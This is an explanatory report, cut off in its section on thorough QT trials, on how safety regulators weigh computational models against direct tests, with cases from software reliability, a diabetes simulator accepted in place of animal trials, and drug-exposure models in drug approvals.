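# How Regulators Weigh Models Against Direct Tests as Evidence of Safety

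## Why regulators cannot rely on testing alone

A safety regulator decides whether a company may sell, build or operate something that could injure people. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) makes this decision for medicines and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) for reactors, while city and county officials make it for most buildings. The regulator has to decide before the product is in wide use, largely on evidence the applicant supplies. It can err by rejecting a safe product or by approving a dangerous one.

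The evidence is of two kinds. A direct test is an observation of the product itself, or of a physical specimen of it, under the conditions of concern: patients take the drug, or a hydraulic jack bends the wing. A model-based argument is a case for safety that rests on calculation, simulation or probabilistic analysis instead. Its core is a model, meaning a computational or mathematical representation of the product, such as a set of equations for the stresses in a wing. (Engineers used the word in this sense long before anyone applied it to AI systems.)

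Regulators have usually started with direct tests. The FDA, in *Premarketing Risk Assessment* (2005), cites a legal duty to run "adequate tests by all methods reasonably applicable" before a drug reaches the market. For airliners, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) requires structural tests unless experience has shown the analysis to be reliable. Yet the FAA concedes in *Proof of Structure* (2014) that proof by test alone is "impractical in most cases", so a large part of the evidence for an aircraft's strength comes from analysis. The NRC goes further in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework for Commercial Nuclear Plants* (2026), which puts analysis, test programs, prototype testing and operating experience side by side and lets applicants combine them. Several industries have therefore long had to decide how far a calculation may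 stand in for a test and what makes it credible. Frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, now raises the same question because some of the disasters that people fear from such systems could not be staged as tests.

### When no direct test is available

Some failures are too rare to appear in any test of feasible length. This is a problem for every industry that promises very low accident rates, and the amount of testing needed to confirm those rates can be calculated.

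Other tests destroy the product, so engineers have to test a different unit from the one that goes into service. An airliner's structure must carry its limit load without harmful permanent deformation and a higher load, the ultimate load, without failure. The FAA notes that tests to ultimate load often leave the structure permanently bent. A manufacturer with few specimens therefore has to choose which loading conditions to test.

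A test can also harm people. No ethics committee would let doctors raise a drug's dose in volunteers until one died, even though that would be the most direct way to find the lethal dose. Engineers also cannot reproduce some events at full scale. They cannot subject a finished forty-storey tower to the earthquake it was designed to withstand, or cut the cooling to a full-size power reactor to see whether the core melts. For reactors, they have used scaled rigs instead.

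### What a run without failures can prove

Suppose that a product fails with probability p in each of n independent trials. The chance that all n trials pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. A perfect record is compatible with any value of p below 1, but it becomes less and less plausible as p rises. Statisticians conventionally draw the line where a perfect record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

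Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is very nearly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p. Hence

p ≈ 3/n

After n trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure probability is 3/n. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) urged fellow surgeons to use this formula when reporting operations with no complications. They credit it to the statistician Hanley and apply it when n exceeds 30. A single failure in the series raises the numerator from 3 to about 4.7.

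Drug regulators already work with numbers of this size. The European Medicines Agency's *Population Exposure* (1995), an international guideline on drugs for long-term use in conditions that are not life-threatening, accepts 100 patients treated for a year. If none of them has a serious reaction, the developer can be reasonably sure that the true one-year rate is no more than 3% (3/n, with n = 100). The guideline anticipates about 1,500 people in total. If none of the 1,500 has a serious reaction, the upper bound is 1 in 500. Developers are not expected to characterise reactions that affect fewer than 1 patient in 1,000.

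The formula also gives the test size that a claim requires, n = 3/p. To rule out a side effect in 1 of 10,000 patients, a developer would need to test about 30,000 patients and find no cases, twenty times the usual number. In a trial of the usual 1,500, there is an 86% chance that no patient would have the side effect. The FDA accepts this and expects some risks to emerge only after approval, when tens of thousands or even millions of people take the drug.

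For a process that runs continuously, testing is measured in operating time instead of number of trials. Showing that the accident rate is no higher than 1 in 10 million reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year) takes about 30 million reactor-years without an accident. A fleet of 400 reactors, roughly the number now operating worldwide, would need 75,000 years to accumulate them, so regulators cannot check goals this strict through operating experience alone.

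Testing software that may fail at most once per billion hours requires three billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years on one machine. The failure limit is reasonable for critical aircraft systems. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) points out that a system failing at this rate still has about a 1 in 10 chance of failing at least once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and each aircraft carries many such systems.

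### Software that must almost never fail

Two papers from 1993 applied this arithmetic to computers that fly aircraft or shut down reactors. In one of them, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) took a requirement at the strict end of the usual range: a failure probability of one in a billion over a ten-hour mission, or one failure per ten billion hours. With one machine on test, the expected wait for the first failure is 1.14 million years. Ten machines shorten it to about 114,000 years and ten thousand to 114, but the systems are so expensive that a test rarely includes more than ten.

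Developers find and remove bugs during testing, and a "reliability growth model" extrapolates the resulting improvement. Butler and Finelli fitted such a trend to data from six programs and assumed, in the method's favour, that it would hold until the program reached the target. Finding the last bug that had to be removed to reach the target would then take about 45,000 years of testing for the best of the six programs and 680,000 for the worst.

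Redundancy can make software more reliable, but the calculated benefit depends on versions failing independently, which testing cannot practically confirm. If three teams write three versions of a program and the computer takes a majority vote, the system fails only when two versions err on the same input. If each version errs once in a million runs, independently of the others, that happens about three times in a trillion runs. Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more coincident errors than independence would allow, presumably because programmers make mistakes on the same hard cases. A longer experiment could still miss such errors. If they occur once in ten million hours, a century of testing will most likely show none, and the engineers will wrongly conclude that the versions are independent.

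The result weakens the case for models as well as tests, because the growth curve and the independence assumption are both models that nobody can check in the range that matters. Butler and Finelli saw only two options, relaxing the requirement or giving up on measuring reliability by experiment, and they liked neither.

Littlewood and Strigini reached the same conclusion by asking what a rational observer should believe. An observer who starts with no opinion about a program and sees it run for t hours without failing should give even odds that it will run for another t hours without failing. Establishing a median life of a billion hours therefore takes a billion hours of running without failure. Prior knowledge can shorten the test, but nearly all the confidence must then come from that knowledge. Someone who wants a median of a million hours and will test for only a thousand must, in effect,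 believe in the million hours before the test begins.

A structural engineer can justify such a belief by designing for worse conditions than the structure will meet, since a beam that holds five tonnes will hold four. Software lacks this continuity, so a correct output for one input is weak evidence about the next, and there is usually no single "load" to increase. A developer's good record provides only limited support. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that an observer who began without an opinion and saw ten successes in ten projects should put the chance of success in the eleventh at 11/12, which is far below the assurance that an airliner needs.

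The aviation industry's software guidelines set no numerical target for software errors, on the ground that no method could support one, and prescribed good development practice instead. Littlewood and Strigini objected that the requirement still applied and that this method of certification could not show the software met it. British nuclear guidelines never allowed safety-critical software to be credited with a failure rate better than one in 10,000 demands, and required other safety systems to provide any further protection needed. Testing can feasibly support a claim at that limit, since it takes about 30,000 failure-free demands.

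Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, found their basic message still valid almost two decades later. They also rejected the fixed numerical ceilings that readers had attributed to them, because the limit depends on the system and on how much testing its developers can do. Some experts they respected opposed assigning any probabilities to design faults, while others defended certification without numbers on the grounds that proof is impossible. They replied to both that nobody can say, without reasoning about probabilities, which practices lead to fewer accidents. This seems right, though it leaves open where the numbers should come from.

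### The terms of a model-based argument

A loaded beam can introduce the vocabulary that regulators use. Suppose a steel beam spans 6 metres between two supports and must hold a machine at its middle. The machine presses down with a force P of 40 kilonewtons, about the weight of four tonnes. For a span L, elementary mechanics gives the largest bending moment as PL/4, here 60 kilonewton-metres. Dividing this by a section modulus of 400 cubic centimetres, which measures how well the shape of the cross-section resists bending, gives a stress of 150 megapascals. This is below the 275 megapascals at which this steel starts to deform permanently. A computer program that uses these equations is a model of the beam.

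**Verification** means checking that the code solves its equations correctly. The engineer calculates the case by hand and checks whether the program also returns 150. A program can pass this check and still describe the wrong beam, such as one with its ends clamped rigidly in a wall.

**Validation** means checking the model's predictions against measurements of the real thing. The engineer fixes strain gauges to the beam, applies 10, 20 and 30 kilonewtons, and compares the readings with the predicted stresses.

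The **context of use** is the exact question a model is used to answer and the model's role in answering it. Here the question might be whether the beam will spring back undamaged from a steady 40 kilonewtons at room temperature. The model's role might be to settle that question alone or only to help pick a beam for a load test. The same model, backed by the same measurements, can be good enough to help pick the beam but not to settle the question alone.

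**Extrapolation** is the use of a model or a test result outside the range of conditions in which someone checked it. If the stress formula has been checked up to 30 kilonewtons, using it at 40 is a small extrapolation. At 80 it gives 300 megapascals, but that figure is wrong because the steel has begun to yield and stress no longer rises in proportion to load. The program's output includes no warning of this. Using the formula for a fire is a larger extrapolation still, because hot steel loses strength and the gauge readings don't show that loss.

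Regulators check this step closely. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, applicants for new reactors must qualify their analytical codes for the range of conditions in which they use them. The FAA sorts aircraft structures by how much they differ from earlier designs. A new kind of structure typically needs strength tests to ultimate load, and one similar to an earlier design needs limited extra testing. A near copy, such as a heavier version of an aircraft with thicker parts in the same layout, may need no further tests.

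A **safety margin** is the distance between the predicted condition and the condition at which failure is expected. Here it is 125 megapascals, because the prediction is 150 and failure is expected at 275. The margin protects against unidentified errors, such as a machine heavier than its label or a weak batch of steel.

**Defence in depth** means having several independent protections, such as a second beam that could hold the machine alone, so that one wrong analysis or one failed part does not cause an accident. The NRC requires it explicitly to compensate for uncertainty, including uncertainty in modelling, and forbids exclusive reliance on any single layer "no matter how robust". Independence is again the difficult part, because two beams from the same bad batch of steel can fail together, as can three programs with the same bug.

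### Why a test also needs an argument

A direct test is not sufficient evidence of safety on its own. The 3/n rule holds only for independent trials under the conditions of concern, and someone has to show that the trials met both requirements.

Even "test only" evidence includes a judgement about untested parts, because the tested specimen may be stronger than parts made later. When an aircraft manufacturer relies on tests alone for a flight structure with a single load path, the FAA therefore requires higher test loads. For metals, it accepts a factor of 1.15 if the manufacturer has no better analysis of how the material varies.

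Tests on scaled-down structures depend on a model, because engineers must correct the results by calculation before applying them at full size. In a half-size copy of a beam, made from the same steel, the beam's own weight produces only half as much stress as in the original. This is because the bending moment from the weight grows with the fourth power of size, while the beam's resistance to bending stress grows only with the cube. An engineer who loads the small beam and doesn't correct the result will overestimate how much load the full-size beam can carry.

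Software is difficult to test because the test cases must match statistically the inputs the program will meet in service. Littlewood and Strigini note that the reliability of the same operating system differs greatly from site to site. Cheap computing has since made very long simulated tests possible, but Littlewood and Strigini observed in 2011 that this shifts the doubt to the simulated environment and to the "oracle", the procedure that decides whether each answer was correct. If the oracle cannot detect a certain kind of error, a program can make that error throughout a test of any length and still have a perfect record.

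Drug trials raise the same problem. The FDA judges a safety database by its size and by how broad a range of patients it covers. For drugs meant for chronic use, it recommends counting only people who took repeated doses toward the 1,500 subjects, because liver damage and blood disorders often do not appear after a single dose. A developer who gave 1,500 volunteers one tablet each and saw no harm could correctly claim an upper bound of 1 in 500 on the rate of harm, but only for people who take one tablet.

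## A diabetes simulator in place of animal trials

In January 2008 the FDA agreed that a computer simulation could replace animal trials, but only in the early testing of algorithms that dose insulin. People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, the hormone that lets the body's tissues take up glucose from the blood, so they have to take insulin for life. The review *In Silico Clinical Trials in Drug Development* puts their number at 9.5 million in 2025. High glucose damages the eyes, kidneys and blood vessels over years, while low glucose is immediately dangerous because the brain runs on glucose and can store only a few minutes' supply. The target range for blood glucose is 70 to 180 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dl).

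An artificial pancreas automates insulin dosing. A sensor under the skin measures glucose, an algorithm calculates the dose, and a pump delivers it. A bad algorithm could overdose a sleeping patient, so regulators wanted evidence of safety before anyone wore the device, and developers got that evidence by testing it on dogs or pigs. *Minimal and Maximal Models to Quantitate Glucose Metabolism*, by Cobelli and Dalla Man, cites a Medtronic system that researchers tried in eight dogs and later in ten people.

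### From simulation to patients in five months

Cobelli's group at the University of Padova and a group at the University of Virginia built the simulator together and asked the FDA to accept it in place of animal trials. *The FDA Accepted Uva/Padova Type 1 Diabetes Simulator* (Cobelli, 2022) dates the acceptance to 18 January 2008. On 17 April, the FDA granted Virginia an investigational device exemption, which permits a study of an unapproved device in people. *In Silico Preclinical Trials* (Kovatchev, Breton and colleagues, 2009) reports that the exemption was based only on simulated tests. It adds that the simulator should not be called FDA-approved, because the agency had accepted it only for certain preclinical experiments.

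The human study began in late June. By October the researchers had tested the system on five patients in Virginia and three in Padova. The University of Virginia (2008) announced excellent overnight control with no low glucose, and said that simulation had cut development time from several years to six months. But seeing no cases in only eight patients still leaves a 95% upper bound of about 31% on the chance that a patient would have low glucose.

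### The equations and the virtual patients

The simulator tracks glucose and insulin as they move between compartments of the body. Dalla Man, Micheletto and colleagues (2014), in *The UVA/PADOVA Type 1 Diabetes Simulator*, give the central equation, for the amount of glucose in the blood plasma:

dGp/dt = EGP + Ra − Uii − E − k1·Gp + k2·Gt

Gp is glucose in the plasma and Gt is glucose in tissues that exchange it more slowly, such as muscle. EGP is the body's own glucose production, mostly by the liver, and Ra is glucose arriving from a meal. The brain and red blood cells consume a constant amount, Uii. The kidneys excrete E, which is zero unless glucose is high. The last two terms represent the exchange between plasma and tissues.

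Insulin acts in two places. It reduces the liver's output:

EGP = kp1 − kp2·Gp − kp3·XL

It also increases the uptake of glucose by the tissues:

Uid = (Vm0 + Vmx·X) · Gt / (Km0 + Gt)

XL and X stand for insulin's action on the liver and on the tissues, and both lag behind the insulin level in the blood. The parameters kp3 and Vmx set how strongly a person responds. The whole model has 13 differential equations and 35 parameters. Nine follow from the requirement that a fasting patient be in a steady state, which leaves 26 that can differ from one person to the next.

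Those 26 came, indirectly, from people without diabetes. A project on "youth pills" for elderly men and women had given 204 volunteers a meal containing chemically labelled glucose, and two other labelled forms of glucose through a drip. The labels let researchers estimate how much glucose came from the meal, how much the liver made and how much the tissues used. The Padova group fitted the model to each volunteer, then calculated each parameter's average and how the parameters varied together.

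No comparable data existed for type 1 diabetes, so the group adapted its model of people without diabetes. In the model, it replaced the pancreas with an insulin pump, raised the liver's resting glucose output and kept the variation between people unchanged. It assumed that children respond more strongly to insulin than adults, and adolescents less strongly. It then drew 100 adults, 100 adolescents and 100 children at random from the resulting distributions. Even the virtual children are therefore based on measurements of adults without diabetes. *Commercially Available U.Va. Diabetes Simulator Accelerating the Pace of Research and Development* (2011), from the University of Virginia, wrongly describes the simulator as based on data from 300 people with type 1 diabetes.

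Earlier simulators represented an average patient, so they were of little use for assessing safety, because an algorithm that suits the average patient can overdose someone unusually sensitive to insulin.

The simulator also models the glucose sensor and the insulin pump. Real sensors sit in the fluid under the skin, where glucose lags behind the blood, and their readings have calibration errors and noise that persists from one reading to the next. Kovatchev and colleagues simulated all three and compared the result with 56 real sensors worn by 28 patients. About 67% of simulated errors were within 10 mg/dl, against 69% of real ones. The pump model releases insulin in discrete steps into the tissue under the skin, and the insulin then seeps into the blood.

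### One meal through the loop

Suppose a virtual adult eats 75 grams of carbohydrate. The carbohydrate passes through two stomach compartments, one for solids and one for liquids, then through the gut, and enters the plasma as glucose. Blood glucose rises, and the simulated sensor registers the rise late and with some error. The algorithm receives only that reading. It calculates a dose and the simulated pump delivers it, but the insulin takes time to reach the blood and longer to act on the liver and muscles. Glucose keeps climbing in the meantime, so the next reading is still high. A badly tuned algorithm then increases the insulin, and the accumulated doses push glucose too low a few hours after the meal.

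Kovatchev and colleagues found this pattern when they simulated a common type of controller that reacts to the size, duration and speed of a glucose deviation. Clinicians had already seen the same effect in patients. A controller that predicts future glucose and has advance notice of the meal generally avoided the low glucose. The comparison was only an illustration, and they acknowledged that different tuning might have prevented the low glucose with the first controller too.

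The right insulin dose varies widely between people. Based on the carbohydrate ratios of the 100 virtual adults, 75 grams of carbohydrate requires between 3.6 and 16.3 units. Researchers can quickly run the same meal through all of them. The review *Diabetes Technology* reports that simulating a day of closed-loop control takes under two seconds.

The simulator can also model accidents too dangerous to stage. In one run the pump jammed at its maximum rate and began emptying its full 300-unit reservoir. A highly sensitive patient who started at 110 mg/dl fell to 70 in 37.5 minutes, while one with low sensitivity took over two hours. A designer can use these times to work out how quickly an alarm must work, but they are extrapolations, since nobody has checked the model against a person receiving such a dose.

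### What the checks found

Before the simulator was accepted, its developers compared it with three sets of observations from people with type 1 diabetes. It reproduced how much a unit of insulin lowers glucose across the population, the glucose traces of children in clinical trials, and the traces of adults in whom doctors had induced moderately low glucose.

Years later, researchers at Padova itself made a stricter comparison. Visentin (2016), in *In Silico Testing of Artificial Pancreas and New Type 1 Diabetes Treatments*, wrote that nobody had yet validated the simulator against clinical trial data from type 1 patients, so he apparently did not count the earlier checks as validation. He took 96 after-meal glucose traces from 24 adults who had each had two 22-hour hospital stays. For each trace, he gave all 100 virtual adults the same food and insulin as the real patient, picked the one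 that matched best, and graded the match on a scale designed for glucose sensors.

Over 99% of the points from the 2008 version were accurate or harmlessly wrong at normal and high glucose, but only 40.7% were at low glucose. The real patients had 37 episodes of low glucose, while their virtual counterparts had 19. This is a serious fault, because low glucose is the main danger of an insulin algorithm, and a simulator that produces too few lows makes an algorithm look safer than it is. The test was also lenient, since it used the best of 100 candidates for each trace. No single virtual adult could match both the dinner and the breakfast of the same real person.

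The 2013 version did much better, with 86.4% of low-glucose points acceptable and 32 episodes. It included two effects that the original left out. Insulin becomes more potent when glucose falls below a threshold, which deepens a low, and the hormone glucagon prompts the liver to release glucose, which counteracts the low. The developers also began discarding randomly drawn patients whose physiology was implausible.

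Neither version accounted for the time of day, so the same meal produced an identical glucose curve at breakfast and at dinner. Dalla Man and colleagues stated that the FDA had accepted the two versions for single-meal scenarios only. In *The UVA/Padova Type 1 Diabetes Simulator Goes From Single Meal to Single Day* (2018), Visentin, Schiavon and colleagues added changes in insulin sensitivity over the day and the rise in glucose that many patients have before waking. They based the changes in insulin sensitivity on a labelled-meal study of just 20 patients, whom Visentin had sorted into seven patterns. The simulator still didn't include exercise when he wrote his thesis, so he had to remove exercise sessions from his clinical data before fitting the model.

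### Why acceptance was easier here

The labelled-glucose studies gave the model an unusually firm basis. Many combinations of liver output and tissue uptake can produce the same glucose curve, so a model fitted only to blood glucose and insulin may match the curve with the wrong combination and then fail when conditions change. Measuring the flows separately ruled out many of these combinations, at least for healthy people eating one meal.

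Animal trials were also a weak alternative to the simulator. They were slow and expensive, and a few dogs can't represent the range of insulin sensitivity among children, adolescents and adults. The simulator's builders made this argument and had an interest in it, but it is hard to dispute for an algorithm whose main risk comes from differences between patients.

Most importantly, the next step was a small human trial under close supervision. In the hospital study that Visentin used, staff drew blood every 30 minutes after meals, and every 15 minutes if glucose was low or about to be. If a prediction had been wrong, staff would probably have given the patient a sugary drink and the algorithm would have been corrected. Regulators now assess "model risk", which combines a model's influence on a decision with the harm a wrong decision would cause. Data from human trials also exposed the simulator's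 fault at low glucose. Kovatchev and colleagues had always described simulation as a prerequisite for clinical trials, not a substitute, because it could eliminate bad algorithms but could not guarantee that a good one would work in patients.

The consortium developing the artificial pancreas added a check on its own members by having investigators send their algorithms for virtual trials to the Jaeb Center, a research organisation with a full copy of the simulator. Cobelli counts 140 submitted versions from about 16 projects.

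Researchers later used the simulator to test whether patients could safely dose insulin from a sensor reading without a confirming finger-prick. They combined 200 virtual bodies with 100 patterns of behaviour and ran each combination with and without a reduced ability to notice low glucose, for 40,000 cases. The FDA approved this use of the Dexcom G5 sensor in 2016, and Cobelli and Dalla Man say the simulations helped at the agency's panel meeting. Because the model informed a decision about a product for sale, its errors mattered more than they had in 2008.

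### The trial that simulation did not replace

The FDA authorised Control-IQ, a closed-loop system, in December 2019 after a conventional randomised trial. In *Six-Month Randomized, Multicenter Trial of Closed-Loop Control in Type 1 Diabetes*, Brown, Kovatchev and colleagues (2019) assigned 168 patients aged 14 to 71, at seven US centres, in a 2:1 ratio to Control-IQ or to a pump and sensor without automatic control. The main outcome was the share of time with glucose between 70 and 180 mg/dl.

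In the closed-loop group, that share rose from 61% to 71%, while in the control group it stayed at 59%. The adjusted difference was 11 percentage points, or about 2.6 hours a day. Time below 70 mg/dl fell slightly relative to the control group. Nobody in either group had severe low blood sugar. One closed-loop patient developed ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid caused by a lack of insulin.

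The trial was not blinded, and 2 Minute Medicine points out that the control group's pumps could not stop insulin delivery in response to a predicted blood sugar low, which may have made the new system look better by comparison. The safety evidence was also limited. None of the 112 closed-loop patients had a severe low, but by the 3/n rule, the 95% upper bound on the six-month risk is still 2.7%.

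Even so, the trial measured things the simulator could not. Patients used the system for six months, during which they exercised, fell ill and misjudged meals. The system was in closed-loop mode for a median of 90% of the time. That figure depends on whether people keep wearing their sensors and tolerate the alarms, so equations for glucose could not have predicted it.

### The wider move away from animal tests

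The FDA accepted the simulator without any change in the law. For drugs, Congress changed the law in December 2022 with the FDA Modernization Act 2.0. The act replaced the statute's reference to "preclinical tests (including tests on animals)" before human trials with "nonclinical tests", and it lists computer models, cell-based tests and organ chips (small devices lined with living human cells) alongside animal tests. It permits the alternatives but does not require the FDA to find them sufficient.

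In April 2025 the FDA published its *Roadmap to Reducing Animal Testing in Preclinical Safety Studies*, which aims to make animal studies the exception within three to five years. It starts with monoclonal antibodies, laboratory-made proteins that bind to a chosen target in the body. In December 2025 the agency issued draft guidance that would let developers of many such antibodies shorten or omit six-month toxicity studies in monkeys. As of 2026, developers still test most new drugs in animals before testing them in people.

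The main scientific objection is that a drug can do harm through interactions between organs. The liver may convert it into a substance that injures the heart. A test on heart cells alone would miss this, and so would a computer model unless someone had thought to include it. Supporters of the change reply that animals also miss serious harms. In 2006 six volunteers in London suffered organ failure after receiving the antibody TGN1412 at one five-hundredth of a dose that monkeys had tolerated. Antibodies are a sensible place to begin, because many bind properly only to the human version of their target.

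The reply shows that animal tests are fallible, but not that the alternatives are reliable. Regulators could place some trust in the diabetes simulator because doctors can lower a volunteer's glucose under supervision, measure what happens and reverse it with sugar. They cannot induce liver failure in volunteers to test a toxicity model.

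## Drug-exposure models in place of clinical trials

Doctors can safely measure the concentration of a drug in a volunteer's blood, so they can check a model that predicts it. Drug companies need to know this concentration for many groups that they would rather not test one by one, such as children, patients with kidney disease and patients taking other medicines. According to the review *Progress in Prediction and Interpretation of Clinically Relevant Metabolic Drug-Drug Interactions*, simulations have guided dose adjustments on drug labels in place of trial results since 2009.

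### Organs, blood flow and enzymes

A physiologically based pharmacokinetic (PBPK) model divides the body into organs connected by the bloodstream. The compartments in a conventional model are abstractions, and modellers set their sizes by fitting a curve to blood samples. In a PBPK model, the liver has the volume, blood flow and enzyme content of a real liver. A modeller can therefore change one of these values, for instance to represent a child, and calculate drug exposure in a situation that nobody has tested.

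For an organ that only stores the drug, the equation is a balance between what arrives and what leaves:

V · dC/dt = Q · (Cin − C/K)

V is the organ's volume, C is the drug's concentration in it, Q is the blood flow and Cin is the concentration in the arriving blood. K is the ratio of the concentration in the tissue to that in the departing blood, so C/K is the concentration in the departing blood. The liver also breaks the drug down, which adds a term:

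V · dC/dt = Q · (Cin − C/K) − CL · C/K

CL represents the activity of the liver's enzymes, in litres of blood per minute. When concentrations are steady, the left side is zero and the liver removes a fraction CL/(Q + CL) of the drug passing through it. With a blood flow Q of 1.5 litres per minute and a CL of 0.5, the liver removes a quarter of the drug.

Drug-exposure models use laboratory measurements of a drug's properties, such as how tightly it binds to proteins and how fast each enzyme breaks it down. Commercial software provides the physiological data and generates virtual people whose organs and enzymes vary.

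### A drug interaction without its own trial

Most PBPK models in drug applications predict interactions between medicines. The liver breaks down many drugs with a family of enzymes known as CYP enzymes, and a second medicine can block one of them. The first drug then builds up. For a swallowed drug that only these enzymes remove, total exposure (the concentration in the blood added up over time) is inversely proportional to their combined activity. Suppose one enzyme does a fraction f of the work and the second medicine leaves a fraction r of that enzyme's activity. Exposure then rises by a factor of

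1 / (1 − f + f·r)

If the enzyme is completely blocked, r is zero and the factor is 1/(1 − f).

Laboratory tests behind the model for deuruxolitinib, a drug for patchy hair loss that the FDA approved in July 2024, greatly overestimated the role of one enzyme. *The Evolution and Future Directions of PBPK Modeling in FDA Regulatory Review* (Li, Sun and Zhang, 2025) describes the case from the agency's review documents. The tests attributed about 87% of the drug's breakdown to the enzyme CYP3A4, so blocking CYP3A4 completely should have raised exposure by a factor of 1/(1 − 0.87), or 7.7. In a clinical trial with itraconazole, a strong CYP3A4 inhibitor, exposure rose by a factor of only 1.27, which implies a CYP3A4 share of 1 − 1/1.27, or about 21%. The company adopted that figure and assigned about 76% to another enzyme, CYP2C9.

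If CYP2C9's share is 76%, blocking the enzyme completely would raise exposure 4.2 times. The full simulation predicted a threefold rise with sulphaphenazole, a strong CYP2C9 inhibitor, which matches the formula if about an eighth of the enzyme's activity remains. The company extrapolated the threefold figure from other clinical data and did not run a dedicated trial of that interaction. The FDA considered the model suitable for guiding dose adjustments. Its results went into the label's advice on combining the drug with medicines that affect the two enzymes, including advice for people who inherit a weak form of CYP2C9.

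The new shares fit the itraconazole trial, but the company never explained why the laboratory result was so inaccurate. Without that trial, doctors relying on the model would have focused on the wrong group of medicines.

### A generic gel without a patient trial

The maker of a generic drug has to show bioequivalence, meaning that its product delivers the active ingredient to the site where it acts at the same rate and to the same extent as the original. Blood samples are enough for most pills. But a gel rubbed on an arthritic knee acts in the joint, and blood levels can misrepresent the amount of drug there. The FDA therefore recommended two human studies for 1% diclofenac gel, an anti-inflammatory treatment for osteoarthritis. One measures blood levels in healthy volunteers, and the other compares the gels' effects in patients with knee osteoarthritis.

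On 16 May 2019 the FDA approved a generic gel whose maker had run the blood study but replaced the patient study with a simulation. This was the first generic approval in which a physiologically based pharmacokinetic (PBPK) model supported the case for bioequivalence, according to agency scientists Tsakalozou, Babiskin and Zhao (2021) in *Physiologically‐based pharmacokinetic modeling to support bioequivalence and approval of generic products*. The maker had also shown that its gel matched the original in structure and drug-release rate, and had no ingredient differences likely to matter.

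The model simulated the movement of diclofenac through the layers of the skin and into the muscle beneath. It had no compartment for joint fluid, so the company used the muscle compartment as a substitute and set its volume to that of the fluid. To test the software, the company built models of skin products covering more than ten active ingredients and compared them with published data.

The model predicted total exposure in the blood at about 1.75 times the measured value for both gels. This was within the twofold error that the FDA accepted, though it had no formal criteria for such models. Predictions for the tissues under the skin did not match published measurements, and the agency considered the model only partially validated. Its own staff then adjusted the model, for example by assuming that diclofenac binds to proteins in muscle as strongly as in blood. This improved the fit, but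 the predictions for joint fluid still disagreed with the one study that had measured the drug there.

The adjusted model simulated 78 volunteers who each used both gels. Regulators normally accept bioequivalence if the 90% confidence interval for the ratio between two products lies between 80% and 125%. The ratio was 97% (88% to 108%) for total exposure in the joint fluid and 93% (85% to 103%) for the peak amount.

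The ratio is more trustworthy than either prediction behind it, because an error in the skin's permeability affects both gels and largely cancels out. An error would not cancel if the gels differed in a property that the model left out. The model left out drying on the skin, for example, and the FDA relied on separate measurements showing that the two gels dried very similarly. The patient trial was a weak alternative, as animal trials had been for the diabetes simulator. Gels of this kind have only a modest effect, so two that deliver different amounts of drug could easily perform alike in patients.

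### How often regulators accept the models

Li and colleagues found that 65 of the 245 new drugs the FDA approved from 2020 to 2024 had PBPK models as pivotal evidence. Of the models' 116 separate uses, 82% concerned drug interactions and only about 3% concerned doses for children. *Physiologically Based Pharmacokinetic Modeling and Simulations in Lieu of Clinical Pharmacology Studies*, a 2025 paper on the leukaemia drug asciminib, estimates that a PBPK model replaced at least ten clinical studies of the drug, although the FDA accepted the model only in part.

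The number of approved drugs is a poor measure of how often regulators trust the models, because the FDA can reject a model and still approve the drug. *Current Use of Physiologically Based Pharmacokinetic modeling in New Medicinal Product Approvals* (Paul et al., 2025) examines this question directly for the European Medicines Agency (EMA). Of 95 applications approved in 2022 and 2023, 25 contained PBPK models, for a total of 65 intended uses. The agency did not consider most of the models qualified for their intended use, and a model must be qualified to serve as key evidence for a decision.

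Two American rejections from 2024 illustrate the reasons. The developer of acoramidis, a heart drug, wanted to use a model instead of a trial to predict the drug's effect on medicines broken down by the enzyme CYP2C9. The prediction depended heavily on a single laboratory measurement of how strongly acoramidis blocks the enzyme. Making that value ten times smaller changed the predicted rise in exposure to the other medicine from just over twofold to more than fivefold. FDA reviewers recommended a clinical study instead.

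The other model was for inavolisib, a breast cancer drug that both blocks the enzyme CYP3A and prompts the body to make more of it. The developer checked the model against data on palbociclib, which the body clears by several routes. Reviewers simulated an increase in CYP3A large enough to halve exposure to midazolam, a drug very sensitive to the enzyme, but palbociclib exposure hardly changed. The model could therefore have matched the palbociclib data even if it got inavolisib's effect on CYP3A wrong. The FDA required clinical studies here too.

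Reviewers can also accept a model for one question and reject it for another. They accepted a model of vorasidenib, a brain tumour drug, for predicting how other medicines would affect the drug, but not for predicting how the drug would speed up the breakdown of other medicines. The label states that interactions of the second kind cannot be ruled out.

A regulator can save effort by judging the software once instead of every model built with it. EMA did this for the first time in July 2025, after a procedure of two and a half years, with Simcyp, the program used in 80% of the American submissions. EMA's *Qualification Opinion for Simcyp Simulator* (2025) covers one version of the program, and only for predicting the average size of interactions through certain CYP enzymes in three contexts of use. Simcyp's maker, Certara (2024), had proposed that developers use the program to predict a new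 drug's effect on other medicines after a clinical study with one sensitive medicine. EMA (2026) reported from a workshop that predictions without any such study were still a future goal. EMA's *Overview of comments received on the draft Qualification Opinion for Simcyp Simulator* includes a request to let predictions differ from observations by up to twofold in some contexts, instead of the usual factor of 1.25, but the agency made no change.

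### The heart-rhythm trial

Regulators have gone further in replacing a trial, once standard for most new drugs, that tests whether a drug lengthens the QT interval. This interval is the time on an electrocardiogram from when the ventricles start to activate electrically until they have recovered. Lengthening it can lead to torsades de pointes, a potentially fatal heart rhythm, and companies had to withdraw several drugs for this reason in the 1990s.

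In 2005 the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), in which regulators and the drug industry agree common guidelines, introduced the "thorough QT" trial. Healthy volunteers take the new drug at a high dose, a placebo, and moxifloxacin, an antibiotic known to lengthen the QT interval slightly. The moxifloxacin shows whether the trial could have detected a small effect. To pass, the developer must rule out an average lengthening of 10 milliseconds or more. The original analysis tested for this separately at each time point after the dose, so unless the trial was large, a random fluctuation at one time point could cause a harmless drug to fail.

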